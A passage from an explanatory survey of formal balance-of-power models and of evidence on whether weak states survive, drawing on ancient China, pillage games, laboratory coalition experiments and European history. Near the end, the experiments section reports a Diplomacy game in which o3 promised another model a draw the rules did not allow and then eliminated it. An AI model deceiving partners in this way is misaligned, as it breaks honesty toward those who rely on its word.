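| Zhao and Yan | 500,000 and 300,000 | 222 BC | 3,100,000 |
| Qi | 600,000 | 221 BC | 3,700,000 |

If we treat soldiers as resources, Qin started with only 22 per cent of the total and was no stronger than Chu. All seven kingdoms were essential, even the weakest. For example, the six kingdoms other than Han could divide into two camps of exactly 1.7 million soldiers each, with Qin, Qi and Yan on one side and Chu, Zhao and Wei on the other, so Han could have tipped the balance either way. By the static theorem, every kingdom should have been able to survive. Qin's remaining rivals together had more soldiers than it did until it took Chu.

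Growth alone therefore cannot explain Qin's victory. Its rivals also failed to unite while they could still have stopped it. Geography was part of the reason, since Qin attacked nearby states and befriended distant ones. Niou and Ordeshook's model leaves out geography, because every actor in it can reach every other.

Qin's strength was also hard to transfer. In the fourth century BC, its minister Shang Yang registered all adult men for military service and taxation, and organised the whole administration around supplying the army. Qin could have given up a province to reassure its neighbours, but its ability to mobilise people was much harder to hand over. The other kingdoms had made similar reforms, though less systematically.

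Niou and Ordeshook's defence is therefore plausible, but it limits what we can conclude from their claim. If a state's advantage comes from better organisation or technology, a transfer of land or money may not remove it. These advantages are also among the most common reasons one state outgrows the rest.

### Promises made by the weak

Even when a transfer is possible, a single one may not be enough to keep the peace if relative strength keeps changing. *Commitment and conflict*, Krainin's doctoral dissertation, calls this a commitment problem, because nobody can make a state honour a bargain after it has grown stronger. Krainin allowed a shift in power to last any number of periods and found that a slow but persistent shift can be enough to cause a preventive war. A lasting difference in economic growth rates could produce such a shift.

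This argument depends on change over time. In his dissertation, *Multilateral War Bargaining*, Krainin (2014) found that three fully informed players who bargain only once always avoid war. Gallop found that war among three such states was possible, so the answer also depends on how they bargain. When Krainin let the players' strength change over time, shifts that led to new alliances could cause war. The alliances also did not always match those the static model would predict.

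*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) extends this approach to a network of any number of countries. The countries are fully informed, and they bargain as each one's military strength changes, partly by chance and partly according to how much it consumes. If they are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads through the whole network.

In many other models, patience makes cooperation easier because patient actors care more about future punishment. Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, explains why patience can make cooperation harder when actors can destroy one another. He modelled firms that can bankrupt their rivals through a price war. Each firm's financial strength varies at random, and a stronger firm is more likely to outlast the others. Much of the reasoning carries over to states.

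Suppose a firm at its strongest, facing rivals at their weakest, has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything. A very patient firm can wait for that moment and then attack, so it will not accept much less than 60 per cent of all future profits. If there are three firms, each can follow the same plan. Together they would require 180 per cent of the profits, so they cannot all be satisfied, much as the three players in the simple majority game could not all be satisfied with 300.

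The firm that is currently strongest knows that its advantage may not last. Its weaker rivals would gladly promise it most of the future profits if it left them alone, and they would mean it. But when one of them later becomes strong, it will prefer its own chance of winning everything to paying what it promised. The strongest firm foresees this, so it attacks at once.

Wiseman proved that, under these conditions, firms fight until at most one remains. A firm's chance of surviving depends on its strength when the fighting starts, so a weak firm has a small chance. The fighting starts "quickly" only by the standards of actors who care about the distant future. A country that valued the next thousand years almost as much as the present could consider a century of peace brief.

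The same conclusion would follow for states if any two that remain must eventually fight and the loser never returns. Even the last two would fight, so war could end for good only when one state was left.

This conflicts with Niou and Ordeshook's claim about free transfers, mainly because the two theories assume different kinds of change. In the 1987 model, growth is predictable and happens once, so a transfer of the right size can offset it in advance. If strength keeps changing at random, a transfer that balances the system now may unbalance it later, and the current winner has no reason to wait.

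### When the rich gain by fighting

Dziubiński and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without random changes in strength. In their model, kingdoms fight their neighbours one at a time, and the winner takes everything the loser has. The stronger side is more likely to win but can lose. With resources x and y, the first ruler's chance of winning is commonly taken to be

x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ),

where γ (gamma) determines how much superior resources matter.

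If γ is above 1, fighting favours the richer side. With γ equal to 2, a ruler with 80 units has an 80 per cent chance of defeating one with 40. Winning would bring its holdings to 120, so it would have 96 on average, more than the 80 it started with. If γ is 0.5, its chance falls to about 59 per cent and its average holdings to 70, so the poorer ruler gains on average by fighting.

Delay is dangerous when fighting favours the richer side. Suppose again that γ is 2 and the ruler with 80 units has rivals with 60 and 40.

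| Plan | Chance of defeating both rivals |
|---|---|
| Attack the 40 first, then the 60 | 64% |
| Attack the 60 first, then the 40 | 59% |
| Wait until one rival has absorbed the other, then attack | 39% |

The richest ruler can always expect to gain by attacking the others one after another, even if they would otherwise stay peaceful. The others therefore know that an attack is coming and that waiting will only make their eventual opponent stronger. As long as three or more rulers remain, even the poorest prefers to attack a neighbour at once. If a chain of neighbours connects every pair of kingdoms, the fighting ends with one ruler.

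As γ becomes very large, the only rulers with a real chance of surviving are those who can attack all the others in some order and be stronger than the next opponent at every step. In the running example of (81, 80, 60, 40), with everyone in reach of everyone else, A, B and C can do this. C can absorb D first and then fight the others with 100 units. D has nobody weaker to attack first, so its chance approaches zero, while each of the others has at least a one-in-four chance. D is again the actor without protection, but two of the three essential actors will also disappear.

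Qin's campaigns fit this model better than they fit the theory of free transfers. Qin first attacked Han, which had one of the two smallest armies, and grew faster with each conquest. But Dziubiński and colleagues chose the case to illustrate how an empire forms, so we cannot infer from it how often such wars end without one. The rulers in their model also cannot form alliances, which are the main protection for the weak in a balance of power. The model shows what to expect when allies cannot or will not help, and by the army estimates this is what happened to Qin's victims.

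### What can keep more than one actor alive

If fighting favours the poorer side, peace becomes possible. A poor ruler would gain on average from a single fight, but it would rather wait until its rivals have merged and there is more to win. Peace can then last because every ruler fears that one attack would start a war that continues until only one is left. Dziubiński and colleagues computed the outcomes for thousands of randomly drawn systems of ten kingdoms and found that peace was more common when the kingdoms had similar resources. But if one ruler is rich enough, the others fight over what it has, and the system ends with a single ruler.

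Even this protection depends on how conquest works. In another version of the model, a defeated ruler loses only one territory at a time. When every kingdom borders every other, a single ruler eventually emerges whichever side fighting favours, because a ruler who has expanded is harder to eliminate. The same is true when only two rulers are left. Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear evidence on how strongly victory in real wars depends on resources. They do cite the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that an army twice as large as its opponent almost never lost.

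Less patient actors can also live together for longer. Krainin and Wiseman found that peace among them is easier to sustain when countries have equal military strength or when something preserves existing inequalities. In both cases, the strong have less reason to fear losing their advantage. Adding or removing countries had no consistent effect on peace, in contrast to Wagner's conclusion that three is the most stable number. Similarly, Wiseman found that a given number of firms may be able to cooperate even if one more or one fewer could not.

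Some actors are worth more to their rivals alive than destroyed. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms at opposite ends of a market each serve the customers nearest to them, and together they earn twice what either could earn alone. Neither would gain by destroying the other, even if it were certain to win. If together they earned only one and a half times as much as a lone survivor, very patient firms could still keep the peace as long as neither ever had more than a 75 per cent chance of winning. Trade could protect a weak actor such as D in the same way, but only if the benefit is large compared with the prize for winning everything.

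The threat of newcomers can have the same effect. A new firm might risk a price war against a single incumbent, but it has little hope against several that fight together. Incumbents that expect new rivals may therefore keep one another in business, but this does not help the newcomer. Around 1900, British shipping cartels jointly cut their prices when new firms entered, especially when the entrant had little money.

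Outside powers can also keep a weak side from losing. *Intervention and Peace* (2017) argues that conflicts without outside intervention are typically short, and counts the Vietnam War and the conflict between Israel and its Arab neighbours among those that outsiders prolonged by maintaining a balance. The weak may survive for decades this way, but only through a long and bloody war. They also need an outsider strong enough to help, and no such outsider exists when the contest includes every major power.

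Two actors that choose how strong to be may end up deterring each other. In a model by the political scientist Fearon, two states each decide in every period whether to build a unit of arms and then, after seeing what the other built, whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least a fixed multiple of the defender's arms. Patient states that greatly value each other's territory build until neither could win by adding one more unit. For example, if an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's arms, two units each are too few, because a state that builds a third while the other does not can attack at once and win. With three each, a fourth unit is not enough to win. Both states survive because strength changes in small steps that each can match, whereas in Wiseman's model an actor may become much weaker through bad luck alone.

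*Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025) models many countries that divide their power between defending themselves, supporting friends and attacking enemies. Each country's power rises or falls depending on how safe it is. The process almost surely converges to an equilibrium of the static game. This is a weaker result than convergence to one dominant country, since an equilibrium may contain several.

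A dominant country may not stay dominant either. Pflueger and Yared (2024), in *Global Hegemony and Exorbitant Privilege*, modelled two countries that borrow to pay for their armies. Investors lend more cheaply to the stronger one, especially when tensions are high, and this helps it stay ahead. In a later version, Pflueger and Yared (2025) found that the same mechanism can make the stronger country's position fragile. The country that starts ahead stays ahead if both can borrow only moderate amounts, but if they can borrow a great deal, lenders who come to expect a change of leader can cause one by moving their money. In the models of conquest, the loser is eliminated and so cannot recover.

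## Who can fight, join or stay out: assumptions that change the survivors

Four actors with 81, 80, 60 and 40 units of resources fare very differently from one model to the next.

| Model | A (81) | B (80) | C (60) | D (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niou and Ordeshook: only actors who can tip a coalition are safe | Survives | Survives | Survives | In danger |
| Horowitz: any coalition able to stop an attack deters it | Loses nothing | Loses nothing | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |
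| Acemoglu and colleagues: winners must be able to trust one another | Dies | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Dziubiński and colleagues: no alliances, and the stronger side almost always wins | May outlast the rest | May outlast the rest | May outlast the rest | Almost certainly dies |

The strongest actor dies in Acemoglu and colleagues' model but can survive in each of the others. Yet most of these models assume that anyone may join any fight, on either side and at any distance. Other theorists have changed parts of this assumption, and each change alters which actors survive.

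### When bystanders stay out

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, a winning coalition must hold more than half of all resources, as if everyone outside it would fight on the other side. In the pillage games introduced by *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006), only the actors who would gain or lose from a new division of wealth take part. Those who would gain can impose it if they are more powerful than those who would lose. Pillage uses up no resources, and the more powerful side always succeeds. In the simplest version, "wealth is power", a coalition's power is its members' total wealth.

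In Niou and Ordeshook's model, a system of three actors with shares of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) is frozen, because the largest actor holds exactly half and would exploit any fight between the other two. In Jordan's game, the second actor can take everything the third has, because 1/3 is more than 1/6 and the largest actor's share does not change. The resulting shares are (1/2, 1/2, 0).

If the third actor stood by while the largest robbed the second, the largest would hold five sixths of the wealth and could then take the rest. A third actor who looked ahead would therefore help the second, and together they would match the largest. When the second robs the third, two equal actors remain and neither can rob the other, so the largest has no reason to prevent it.

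The third actor can turn a losing coalition into a winning one, which makes it essential and so safe under Theorem 1. Here it still loses everything, because the others can decide the outcome without forming a coalition.

Jordan used an older idea, the stable set, to find which divisions can last. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proposed it as their original solution for games of this kind. A stable set is a collection of divisions that meets two conditions:

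- No division in the set can replace another one in the set.
- Every division outside the set can be replaced by one inside it.

Here, one division can replace another if the actors who would gain are strong enough to impose it. The core contains the divisions that no other division can replace. When wealth is power, these are only the divisions in which one actor owns everything or two own half each. The stable set is larger. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung 2008) restates Jordan's theorem that this set consists of all the divisions in which every share is either zero or a power of one half, such as 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8.

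For three actors, this adds (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and its rearrangements to the core. The two smaller actors are equal to each other and together match the largest. With shares of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), they still match the largest together, but they are unequal, and the weaker one loses as a result.

Jordan also proved that the divisions in a stable set are the ones that nobody can profitably disturb when the actors are farsighted. This assumes that they all share the same expectations about where each seizure will lead, and take sides according to how they will end up.

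Equal actors can therefore coexist if there are one, two, four, eight and so on. For near-equals, the theory of self-enforcing coalitions gives one, three, seven and fifteen. Most of this difference comes from the treatment of ties, since the self-enforcing rule gives the first sequence too if we allow exact ties. Jordan's balances are therefore as easily upset as the one in which a near-predominant actor holds exactly half the resources.

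### What pillage does to the running example

Half of the 261 units is 130.5, a quarter is 65.25 and an eighth is about 32.6. No actor in the running example holds any of these amounts, so the division cannot last. Nine stable divisions could replace it directly, including these four.

| Final holdings of A, B, C and D | Who gains, with their original resources | Who loses, with their original resources |
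|---|---|---|
| (130.5, 130.5, 0, 0) | A and B, 161 | C and D, 100 |
| (130.5, 65.25, 65.25, 0) | A and C, 141 | B and D, 120 |
| (0, 130.5, 65.25, 65.25) | B, C and D, 180 | A, 81 |
| (130.5, 32.6, 65.25, 32.6) | A and C, 141 | B and D, 120 |

D ends with nothing in five of the nine divisions, A and B in two each, and C in one. The outcome depends on which division the actors expect, so these counts are not probabilities. None of the four is guaranteed to survive, and D could also end up richer than it began.

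### When numbers count as well as wealth

A poor actor may still have soldiers, allies at home or a strong position. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, gave each actor an intrinsic strength that nobody can take away. The power of a coalition is the sum of

xᵢ + vᵢ

over its members, where xᵢ is an actor's share of the wealth and vᵢ is its intrinsic strength. Larger coalitions have an advantage because every member brings some strength of its own.

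Giving actors strength that doesn't depend on wealth can ruin a poor actor rather than help it. Suppose each of three actors has an intrinsic strength of 2, so that its power is 2 plus its share of the wealth. Any two actors can then overpower the third, because even an actor who owned everything would have a power of only 3 against their 4. The division (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is no longer stable, because the two poorer actors have a combined power of 4.5 against 2.5 and can take the richest actor's half. The only stable set now consists of the three divisions in which two actors hold half each and one has nothing.

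The excluded actor can try to regain wealth by offering another actor a larger share. At (0, 1/2, 1/2), the first actor might offer the second three quarters of the wealth to help rob the third. Together they would have enough power, but the second actor would then be the richest, and the other two could take everything from it and keep half each. The second actor foresees this and refuses. Kaplan's warning protects weak actors in other models, but here it keeps an actor with nothing from recovering.

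Kerber and colleagues found that this set remains stable when actors have unequal intrinsic strengths, as long as the gap between the strongest and weakest is no more than 1/2. With a wider gap, the strongest actor could rob the weakest of its half even with no wealth of its own. No stable set then exists, and the theory makes no prediction. This happens for many combinations of strengths, which makes these games hard to test.

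In a few special cases, all three actors can keep some wealth. For example, if one actor has an intrinsic strength of 1/2 and the others have none, it can hold a quarter of the wealth while the others hold three eighths each. Its total power is then 3/4, equal to that of the other two combined. If its intrinsic strength were above 1, it would take everything. Kerber and colleagues suggest that intrinsic strength might come from better internal cohesion or a more central location.

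Weak actors do better if each addition to wealth adds less power than the last. If a coalition's power is the sum of the square roots of its members' shares of wealth, the distribution (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) is stable, because the two actors with a sixth each are together as powerful as the one with two thirds. If power were proportional to wealth, the largest actor would absorb the other two.

At the opposite extreme, Jordan and Obadia's *Stable sets in majority pillage games* studies a game in which a larger group always beats a smaller one, however wealthy, and wealth only breaks ties between groups of equal size. Again, only the actors directly affected count. With an odd number of actors, the stable set that treats everyone alike divides all the wealth equally among a bare majority. With five actors, for example, three get a third each and two get nothing.

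One very strong actor does not necessarily determine the outcome either. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) constructs a game in which one actor can rob three weaker ones at almost any division of wealth. At four particular divisions, the three together are just strong enough to resist. The game has two stable sets. Each contains two of those four divisions, plus the division in which the strong actor owns everything. Mackenzie and colleagues designed this artificial game to disprove a conjecture that pillage games never have more than one stable set. It also shows that the divisions the weak can defend may depend on shared expectations as well as on strength.

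### When friends and enemies are fixed

Actors in pillage games join whichever side benefits them. *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments* (Li, Morse and colleagues, 2017) instead treats alignments as given. In its power allocation game, any two countries are friends, enemies or neither. Each country divides its power among its own reserves, help for friends and attacks on enemies.

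A country's threat is the total its enemies send against it. Its support is everything it holds in reserve or sends against enemies, plus what its friends send to help it. It is safe if support exceeds threat, precarious if they are equal and unsafe if threat is greater. Safe and precarious countries survive. Every country puts its own survival first, then wants its friends to survive and its enemies to fall. The allocations are in equilibrium if no country can do better by changing only its own allocation.

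In *The Power Allocation Game on A Network*, Li and Morse (2018) consider three countries with powers of 8, 6 and 4, all enemies of one another. They give four equilibria with different survivors.

| Survivors | The 8 sends | The 6 sends | The 4 sends | Threats to the 8, 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 | 4 against the 6, 2 against the 4 | 2 against the 8, 4 against the 4 | 4 against the 6 | 2, 8 and 6 |
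| Only the 6 | 4 against each | 5 against the 8, 1 against the 4 | 4 against the 8 | 9, 4 and 5 |
| Only the 4 | 6 against the 6, 2 against the 4 | 6 against the 8 | 3 against the 8, 1 against the 6 | 9, 7 and 2 |
| All three | 5 against the 6, 3 against the 4 | 5 against the 8, 1 against the 4 | 3 against the 8, 1 against the 6 | 8, 6 and 4 |

A country without friends cannot save itself by redeploying its forces, because its support is the same whether it keeps them or sends them against an enemy. Its survival depends on where the others send their forces, and the weakest country can outlive both of its enemies if they exhaust themselves against each other. Li and Morse compare this to 1791, when Catherine the Great hoped to entangle Austria and Prussia in a conflict with France so that she would be free to act elsewhere.

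Li and colleagues proved in general that if all countries are enemies and each is weaker than the rest combined, then for any country there is an equilibrium in which it alone survives. In the running example, D could be the only survivor. A and B would send 50.5 units against each other, A and C 30.5, and B and C 29.5. This would use up all their power and leave each exactly matched. D could then divide its 40 units equally against the three, and all would fall.

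D's victory would be insecure, because A could destroy D by turning 41 of its units on it, although C would then survive. A's choice depends on whether it would rather see C or D fall, which the basic assumptions about preferences don't specify. There is also an equilibrium in which all four survive. Li and colleagues end by asking whether countries can steer towards the equilibria in which they survive.

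Özgüler gave a more hopeful answer in a similar model, where states have no friends and allocate their resources against one another in peacetime. If no state is dominant, and all are cautious and seek as much security as they can get, any two states allocate equal amounts against each other. Every state is then equally, and only barely, secure. But he describes this balance as precarious and difficult to reach, especially when there are many strong states.

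Friends make survival more certain only if they have strength to spare. Li and colleagues proved that a group of mutual friends survives in every equilibrium if its members together are at least as powerful as all their enemies. In one of their examples, a country with 6 units of power faces an enemy with 9. Its friend has the 3 units it lacks but uses them to defend itself against an enemy that also has 3, so the country falls.

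Countries in this game also gain no resources by attacking. They attack their enemies because they want them to fall, so a country with no enemies survives even if it has no power. In Theorem 1, by contrast, countries have a reason to attack D even if they don't dislike it, because they can take its 40 units.

### When distance limits who can fight

In the running example, the actors can attack one another equally well from anywhere. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose dropped this assumption in "Geography, balancers, and central powers", a chapter of their 1989 book. They thought it fundamentally difficult to find a measure of resources that adequately captures what a leader must do to keep a country independent. The chapter opens with Stephen Walt's remark that a Soviet strategic planner granted one wish should ask to move his country somewhere else.

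Location also affects who can act as a balancer, a country that keeps others from dominating by shifting its support. Niou and Ordeshook (1987) concluded in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems* that only specific countries, such as Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, can play this part in a stable system. A central country, such as Germany between 1871 and 1945, faces different strategic demands from countries on the periphery. Ordeshook and colleagues describe a fundamental conflict between the concepts of balancer and central power.

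A change to the running example shows how much distance can matter. Imagine that D is an island, and that A, B and C can each bring only a fifth of their strength across the water. Together they could land 44.2 units, enough to defeat D's 40, but no two could land more than 32.2, so D needs to keep only one of them at home. However the three plan to divide D's 40 units, at least one will get no more than 13.3. D can offer that actor 14 units to stay out and keep 26. On the mainland, where any two attackers are enough, D would have to promise nearly 80.

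If the water weakens D's forces just as much, D is safe but of little use as an ally, since it can send only 8 units to a war on the mainland. A balancer needs to be hard to invade and still able to intervene abroad, which may be why few countries can be one.

A central power has the opposite problem. Suppose M lies between P and Q, each of the three has 100 units of resources, and P and Q cannot reach each other. P and Q can attack M together. M cannot tempt P with a share of Q's resources, because P's forces cannot reach Q and M alone is no stronger than Q. If all three could reach one another, each would have a possible ally against any attacker. M's best remaining protection is that eliminating M would make P and Q neighbours, and the stronger could then absorb the weaker.

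Jung added distance to the game in which wealth is power. His actors can travel between regions, but they can combine their power only when they are in the same one, and a coalition cannot rob people in two regions at once. With three actors, a division such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) can then belong to a stable set if the two weaker actors live apart. Jung considered such divisions implausible because the richest actor could rob one of the others and then travel to the second. When he assumed that actors look ahead, the same divisions of wealth lasted with or without distance. Distance therefore protected D in the island example because it weakened the attackers, and it would offer D little protection if it only delayed them.

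### When war is costly and its outcome uncertain

Allies are also less reliable when joining a war is a gamble. In Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), a threatened state can devote more of its own resources to defence, try to bargain, or seek allies. In the three-state model, one state decides whether to attack, and a state that it leaves alone can help the attacker, help the target or wait. Fighting uses up resources, and either side may win. The war changes the survivors' strengths, and they then have to deal with one another. Özgüler reports that Powell found no general tendency to balance.

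A simple calculation shows why there might be none. Suppose that three states have resources of 120, 100 and 80, and the largest attacks the middle one. The smallest can join either side or stay out. Each side's chance of winning depends on its combined resources, by the formula Dziubiński and colleagues used for kingdoms, with γ equal to 2 so that fighting favours the richer side. The winners divide the losers' resources in proportion to their own. Assume for now that war uses up no resources.

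| Choice of the smallest state | Chance that its side wins | Its average holdings if the survivors then keep the peace | Its chance of outlasting everyone if they fight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the attacker | 80% | 96 | 25% |
| Join the target | 69% | 92 | 27% |
| Stay out | Not in the war | 80 | 12% |

If the survivors will leave one another alone, the smallest state gains most on average by helping the attacker. If they will fight until one remains, it should help the target, because it would then face a weaker final opponent. When γ is 0.5 and fighting favours the poorer side, staying out is best in both cases. In the first case, staying out leaves the smallest state with 80 units, compared with an average of 70 or 73 if it joins a side. In the second, it has a 38 per cent chance of outlasting everyone if it stays out, compared with about 26 per cent if it joins.

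The cost of war can also change the choice. Even when fighting favours the richer side and peace will follow, the smallest state does better to stay out if joining the attacker would cost it more than 16 units on average. A state that puts survival first would also stay out if it trusted the later peace, since joining either side risks destruction. All three responses can therefore be sensible for the same state with the same resources. Shirkey and Savic (2017) also considered hiding from a threat and buck-passing, which means leaving another state to do the fighting.

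This uncertainty removes much of the protection that Theorem 1 offers the target. The middle state is essential in (120, 100, 80), but the smallest may still prefer to help the attacker or stay out. Even if the smallest helps the middle state, the two lose 31 per cent of the time.

### The assumptions that decide a weak actor's fate

A weak actor's prospects depend on what the others want. If only enmity leads to war, a weak actor with no enemies is safe, but if the others want resources, it is safe only if robbing it would weaken or endanger the attacker. That depends on who will enter the fight. Letting bystanders intervene doesn't help D if they would rather take a share of its resources than defend it. D benefits greatly if distance forces its attackers to act together, because it can then buy off one of them.

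D's prospects depend just as much on what happens after the seizure. D is useful to B and C if they would otherwise face each other alone, but much less useful if the loser of the first war survives and can restrain them, or if they are willing to gamble on a second war. D's prospects also depend on how quickly wealth turns into power, both in a single battle and through growth.

Knowing that D has 40 units does not answer any of these questions, so even an exact measure of relative strength is not enough to predict whether a weak actor will survive.

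## Evidence from experiments and history

Researchers running a laboratory experiment can decide who may fight, what each player holds and what happens to the losers, so only the players' behavior is unknown. Historical cases involve real stakes, but scholars disagree about how much power each state had, and few cases are alike.

### Seven players on the Internet

Van Belle had people play a seven-player game of international politics over the Internet, which let him complete enough games for statistical analysis in a short time. The game was much more complex than any formal model, though far simpler than real diplomacy. He recorded the distributions of power that arose and compared them with the number of players left at the end. He took four propositions about power, the number of actors and survival from earlier theory, including Wagner's, and turned them into five hypotheses he could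 test with the games.

This design is better suited to claims about how many actors survive than to Theorem 1, which concerns which ones do. If four of seven players last to the end, the count alone does not show whether those four could turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The distributions of power also arose during play, so an even distribution might accompany survival without causing it. For example, a group of cautious players might both spread power evenly and spare one another.

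### Three players and one prize

The experiment that Jandoc published with Juarez shows which players survived. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) describes how 132 students at the University of Hawai‘i played in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. In each game, a randomly chosen player proposed a coalition with a majority of the power, and its members voted on it. If they accepted, anyone outside the coalition left the game, and the members could then eliminate one another under the same rules. The final survivors divided a prize, usually $5, in proportion to their power. With a $5 prize, three survivors got $1, $1.75 and $2.25, and a sole survivor got the full amount.

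Acemoglu and colleagues' theory of self-enforcing coalitions predicts that all three will survive, because nobody should agree to pair with a stronger partner. Theorem 1 also implies that all three are safe. The economist Gordon Tullock took the gloomier view that juntas always decay into dictatorships.

The early results mostly supported Tullock. In the first few paid games, at least half of the groups ended in a "dictatorship", with a single survivor. All three players survived in about 30 per cent of the early games and about 40 per cent of the later ones. The weakest player, with 20, could never be the sole survivor because it was the weaker member of any pair.

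The opening proposals show how this happened.

| Proposer's power | Keep all three | Pair with the 20 | Pair with the 35 | Pair with the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | – | 34% | 6% |
| 35 | 20% | 73% | – | 7% |
| 45 | 33% | 40% | 27% | – |

The stronger players mostly offered to pair with the weakest, who accepted about 40 per cent of the time. After they paired, the stronger partner later eliminated the weaker in at least 70 per cent of cases. Being the strongest didn't protect a player either, because the player with 45 was left out when the middle player made the offer.

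A player with 35 who proposed a pair with the weakest earned $2.84 on average, compared with $1.80 for proposing that everyone stay. If the weakest refused, all three still survived 70 per cent of the time, so the proposer lost little by asking.

Kaplan's warning was therefore sound, but it protects the others only if the weak follow it. In the theory, all players look ahead and know that the others do too, but in the laboratory a strong player had reason to gamble that its partner would not look ahead. A single short-sighted acceptance could remove two players. Jandoc classed 44 per cent of the students as playing mainly as the theory prescribes, 23 per cent as short-sighted, and 33 per cent as exploiting the short-sighted.

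With practice, the group that followed the theory grew from 41 per cent in the early games to 55 per cent in the later ones, while the short-sighted group fell from 29 to 19 per cent. Higher stakes may also have helped. All three players survived in more than 60 per cent of the final games with a $50 prize, compared with about 40 per cent of those with a $5 or $20 prize. Only five sessions had the $50 prize, so a comparison of whole sessions could not rule out chance, but a regression on the individual results did find an effect.

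But these students learned by losing, and each loss cost them a dollar or two. A state that joins the wrong partner may not survive to choose again. States can learn from what happened to others, if there are enough earlier cases and their leaders think those cases apply.

The experiment is a hard test of foresight, but it cannot distinguish between the main theories, because they make the same prediction for three players when none is predominant. A test with four players would distinguish them. With powers of (81, 80, 60, 40), Theorem 1 implies that the weakest player is in danger, while the theory of self-enforcing coalitions predicts that the others will eliminate the strongest. The students also could not give up power in exchange for safety, so the experiment did not test the transfers on which Theorem 1 partly relies.

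Similar games have been played by AI systems. In 2025 the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate in private and can break any promise. Every reported that in one game OpenAI's o3 built a coalition against the leading player, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To recruit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, o3 promised a four-way draw, which the game did not allow, and it later eliminated Claude and won. The coalition against the leader fits the idea of balancing, but Claude was then eliminated once it was no longer useful, much like the students who joined a stronger partner. One game cannot show how often this happens. The models also differed in how well they could persuade others and detect deception, and a comparison of their resources would not capture those differences.

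### Europe's great powers before 1914

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, who formulated Theorem 1, tested their theory on Europe between the founding of the German Empire and the First World War. In *Great-power alliance formation, 1871–1914* (1989), they admit that any abstract assumptions about events this complex must conflict to some extent with what we believe about reality. They concluded that the period's alliances were consistent with the values their theory assigns to different coalitions. The behaviour of Germany and Britain also fitted the roles of central power and balancer.

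The next chapter, *European conflict resolution, 1875–1914*, turns from alliances to disputes. Even in a system where every power survives, one power can threaten another to gain some smaller advantage. Niou and his co-authors therefore asked whether the gains and losses that the powers accepted kept every power safe. They thought the powers could keep the system stable by making adjustments among themselves, whereas Partha Chatterjee had argued in 1975 that flexible alliances keep a system stable only if the core powers can all grow at the expense of outsiders.

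The theory's clearest success in this period is that no great power destroyed another for more than forty years. The alliances are weaker evidence, because many different alliances would have fit the theory. If six powers are equally strong, any four of them have a majority, which makes 15 minimal winning coalitions, and each power belongs to 10. Calculating each coalition's value narrows the choice, but the result depends on estimates of power that historians can dispute.

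These decades are also weak evidence against Chatterjee. Britain, France, Germany and Italy were all taking colonies at the time, and by 1914 European powers ruled nearly all of Africa. The great powers may have spared one another because their alliances were flexible, or because they could take so much territory elsewhere. A better test would be a period in which they had nowhere else to expand.

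The five major European powers formed 55 alliances between 1814 and 1914, at intervals that look random, as one would expect if each power were free to deal with any other. But this flexibility tended to decline before an upheaval such as a general war, when new alliances became rarer. Rigid alliances are one of the conditions under which the balance is supposed to fail.

The tests end just before the hardest case, the war that began in 1914. The outbreak of war does not contradict Theorem 1, which predicts survival rather than peace, but Austria-Hungary, one of the great powers, did not survive the war. The empire broke up along national lines as it was losing, so its enemies were not simply dividing its resources. An actor in the model cannot break up from within, because it can lose resources only to other actors.

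States balanced no more reliably between the wars. The Soviet Union made a pact with Nazi Germany in 1939, and several East European states also aligned with Germany. Snyder concluded in *Alliances, balance, and stability* that the 1930s do not support the claim that states usually balance, although he thought the decade was atypical.

### Hegemony in older systems

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory largely to explain modern Europe, so evidence from Europe cannot show that it holds elsewhere. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) collected eight studies of balancing in other settings, including the Assyrian Middle East, ancient India, the rise of Rome and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They report that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". By hegemony they mean that one state effectively controls the foreign policy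 of others.

This outcome might still have been a near miss for the theory, if states had tried to balance and had simply been too weak. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also considered how states responded while the danger was growing, and why those responses might fail:

- Stopping a conqueror benefits every threatened state, so each would rather let the others pay for it.
- A rising power can bribe some of its opponents to stay out or change sides.
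- Rulers who want to copy a rival's military reforms may face resistance from powerful groups at home.
- Leaders often cannot tell which of several ambitious states is the greatest threat, and weakening one may help another.

None of these problems arises in the static model behind Theorem 1, but the theorem is not a claim that a balance must form. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009) reviews four books on the subject and finds strong evidence against the idea that a balance is the "normal condition" of international politics. It also separates theories about how power comes to be evenly spread from theories about when states resist a stronger rival. Theorem 1 is narrower than either kind, since it covers only who could save themselves if everyone calculated correctly. The older cases count against the theorem when states that could have saved themselves did not, as happened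 to Qin's victims in ancient China.

Historical cases count against the rule that a predominant actor absorbs the rest. Kaufman and colleagues treat hierarchy as a matter of degree, running from loose leadership through suzerainty to a single empire. Ming China was far stronger than Korea, yet it accepted tribute and left the Korean king to govern. It conquered Vietnam in 1407, but rebels drove its armies out twenty years later. Weak states can therefore survive under a hegemon, as long as survival does not require full independence.

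Defeated great powers have often come back as well. James Davis, a political scientist in Munich, observes that no state has ever built a world empire, and that victors rarely divide a defeated state among themselves. More often, the defeated state rejoins the system within a few years. France lost to a coalition of all the other great powers in 1815 and had joined their councils by 1818. This fits the models in which losers survive and winners may need them later. It fits poorly with the original version of the theory of self-enforcing coalitions, in which defeat is final, though that version was meant for juntas.

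### Three systems of three powers

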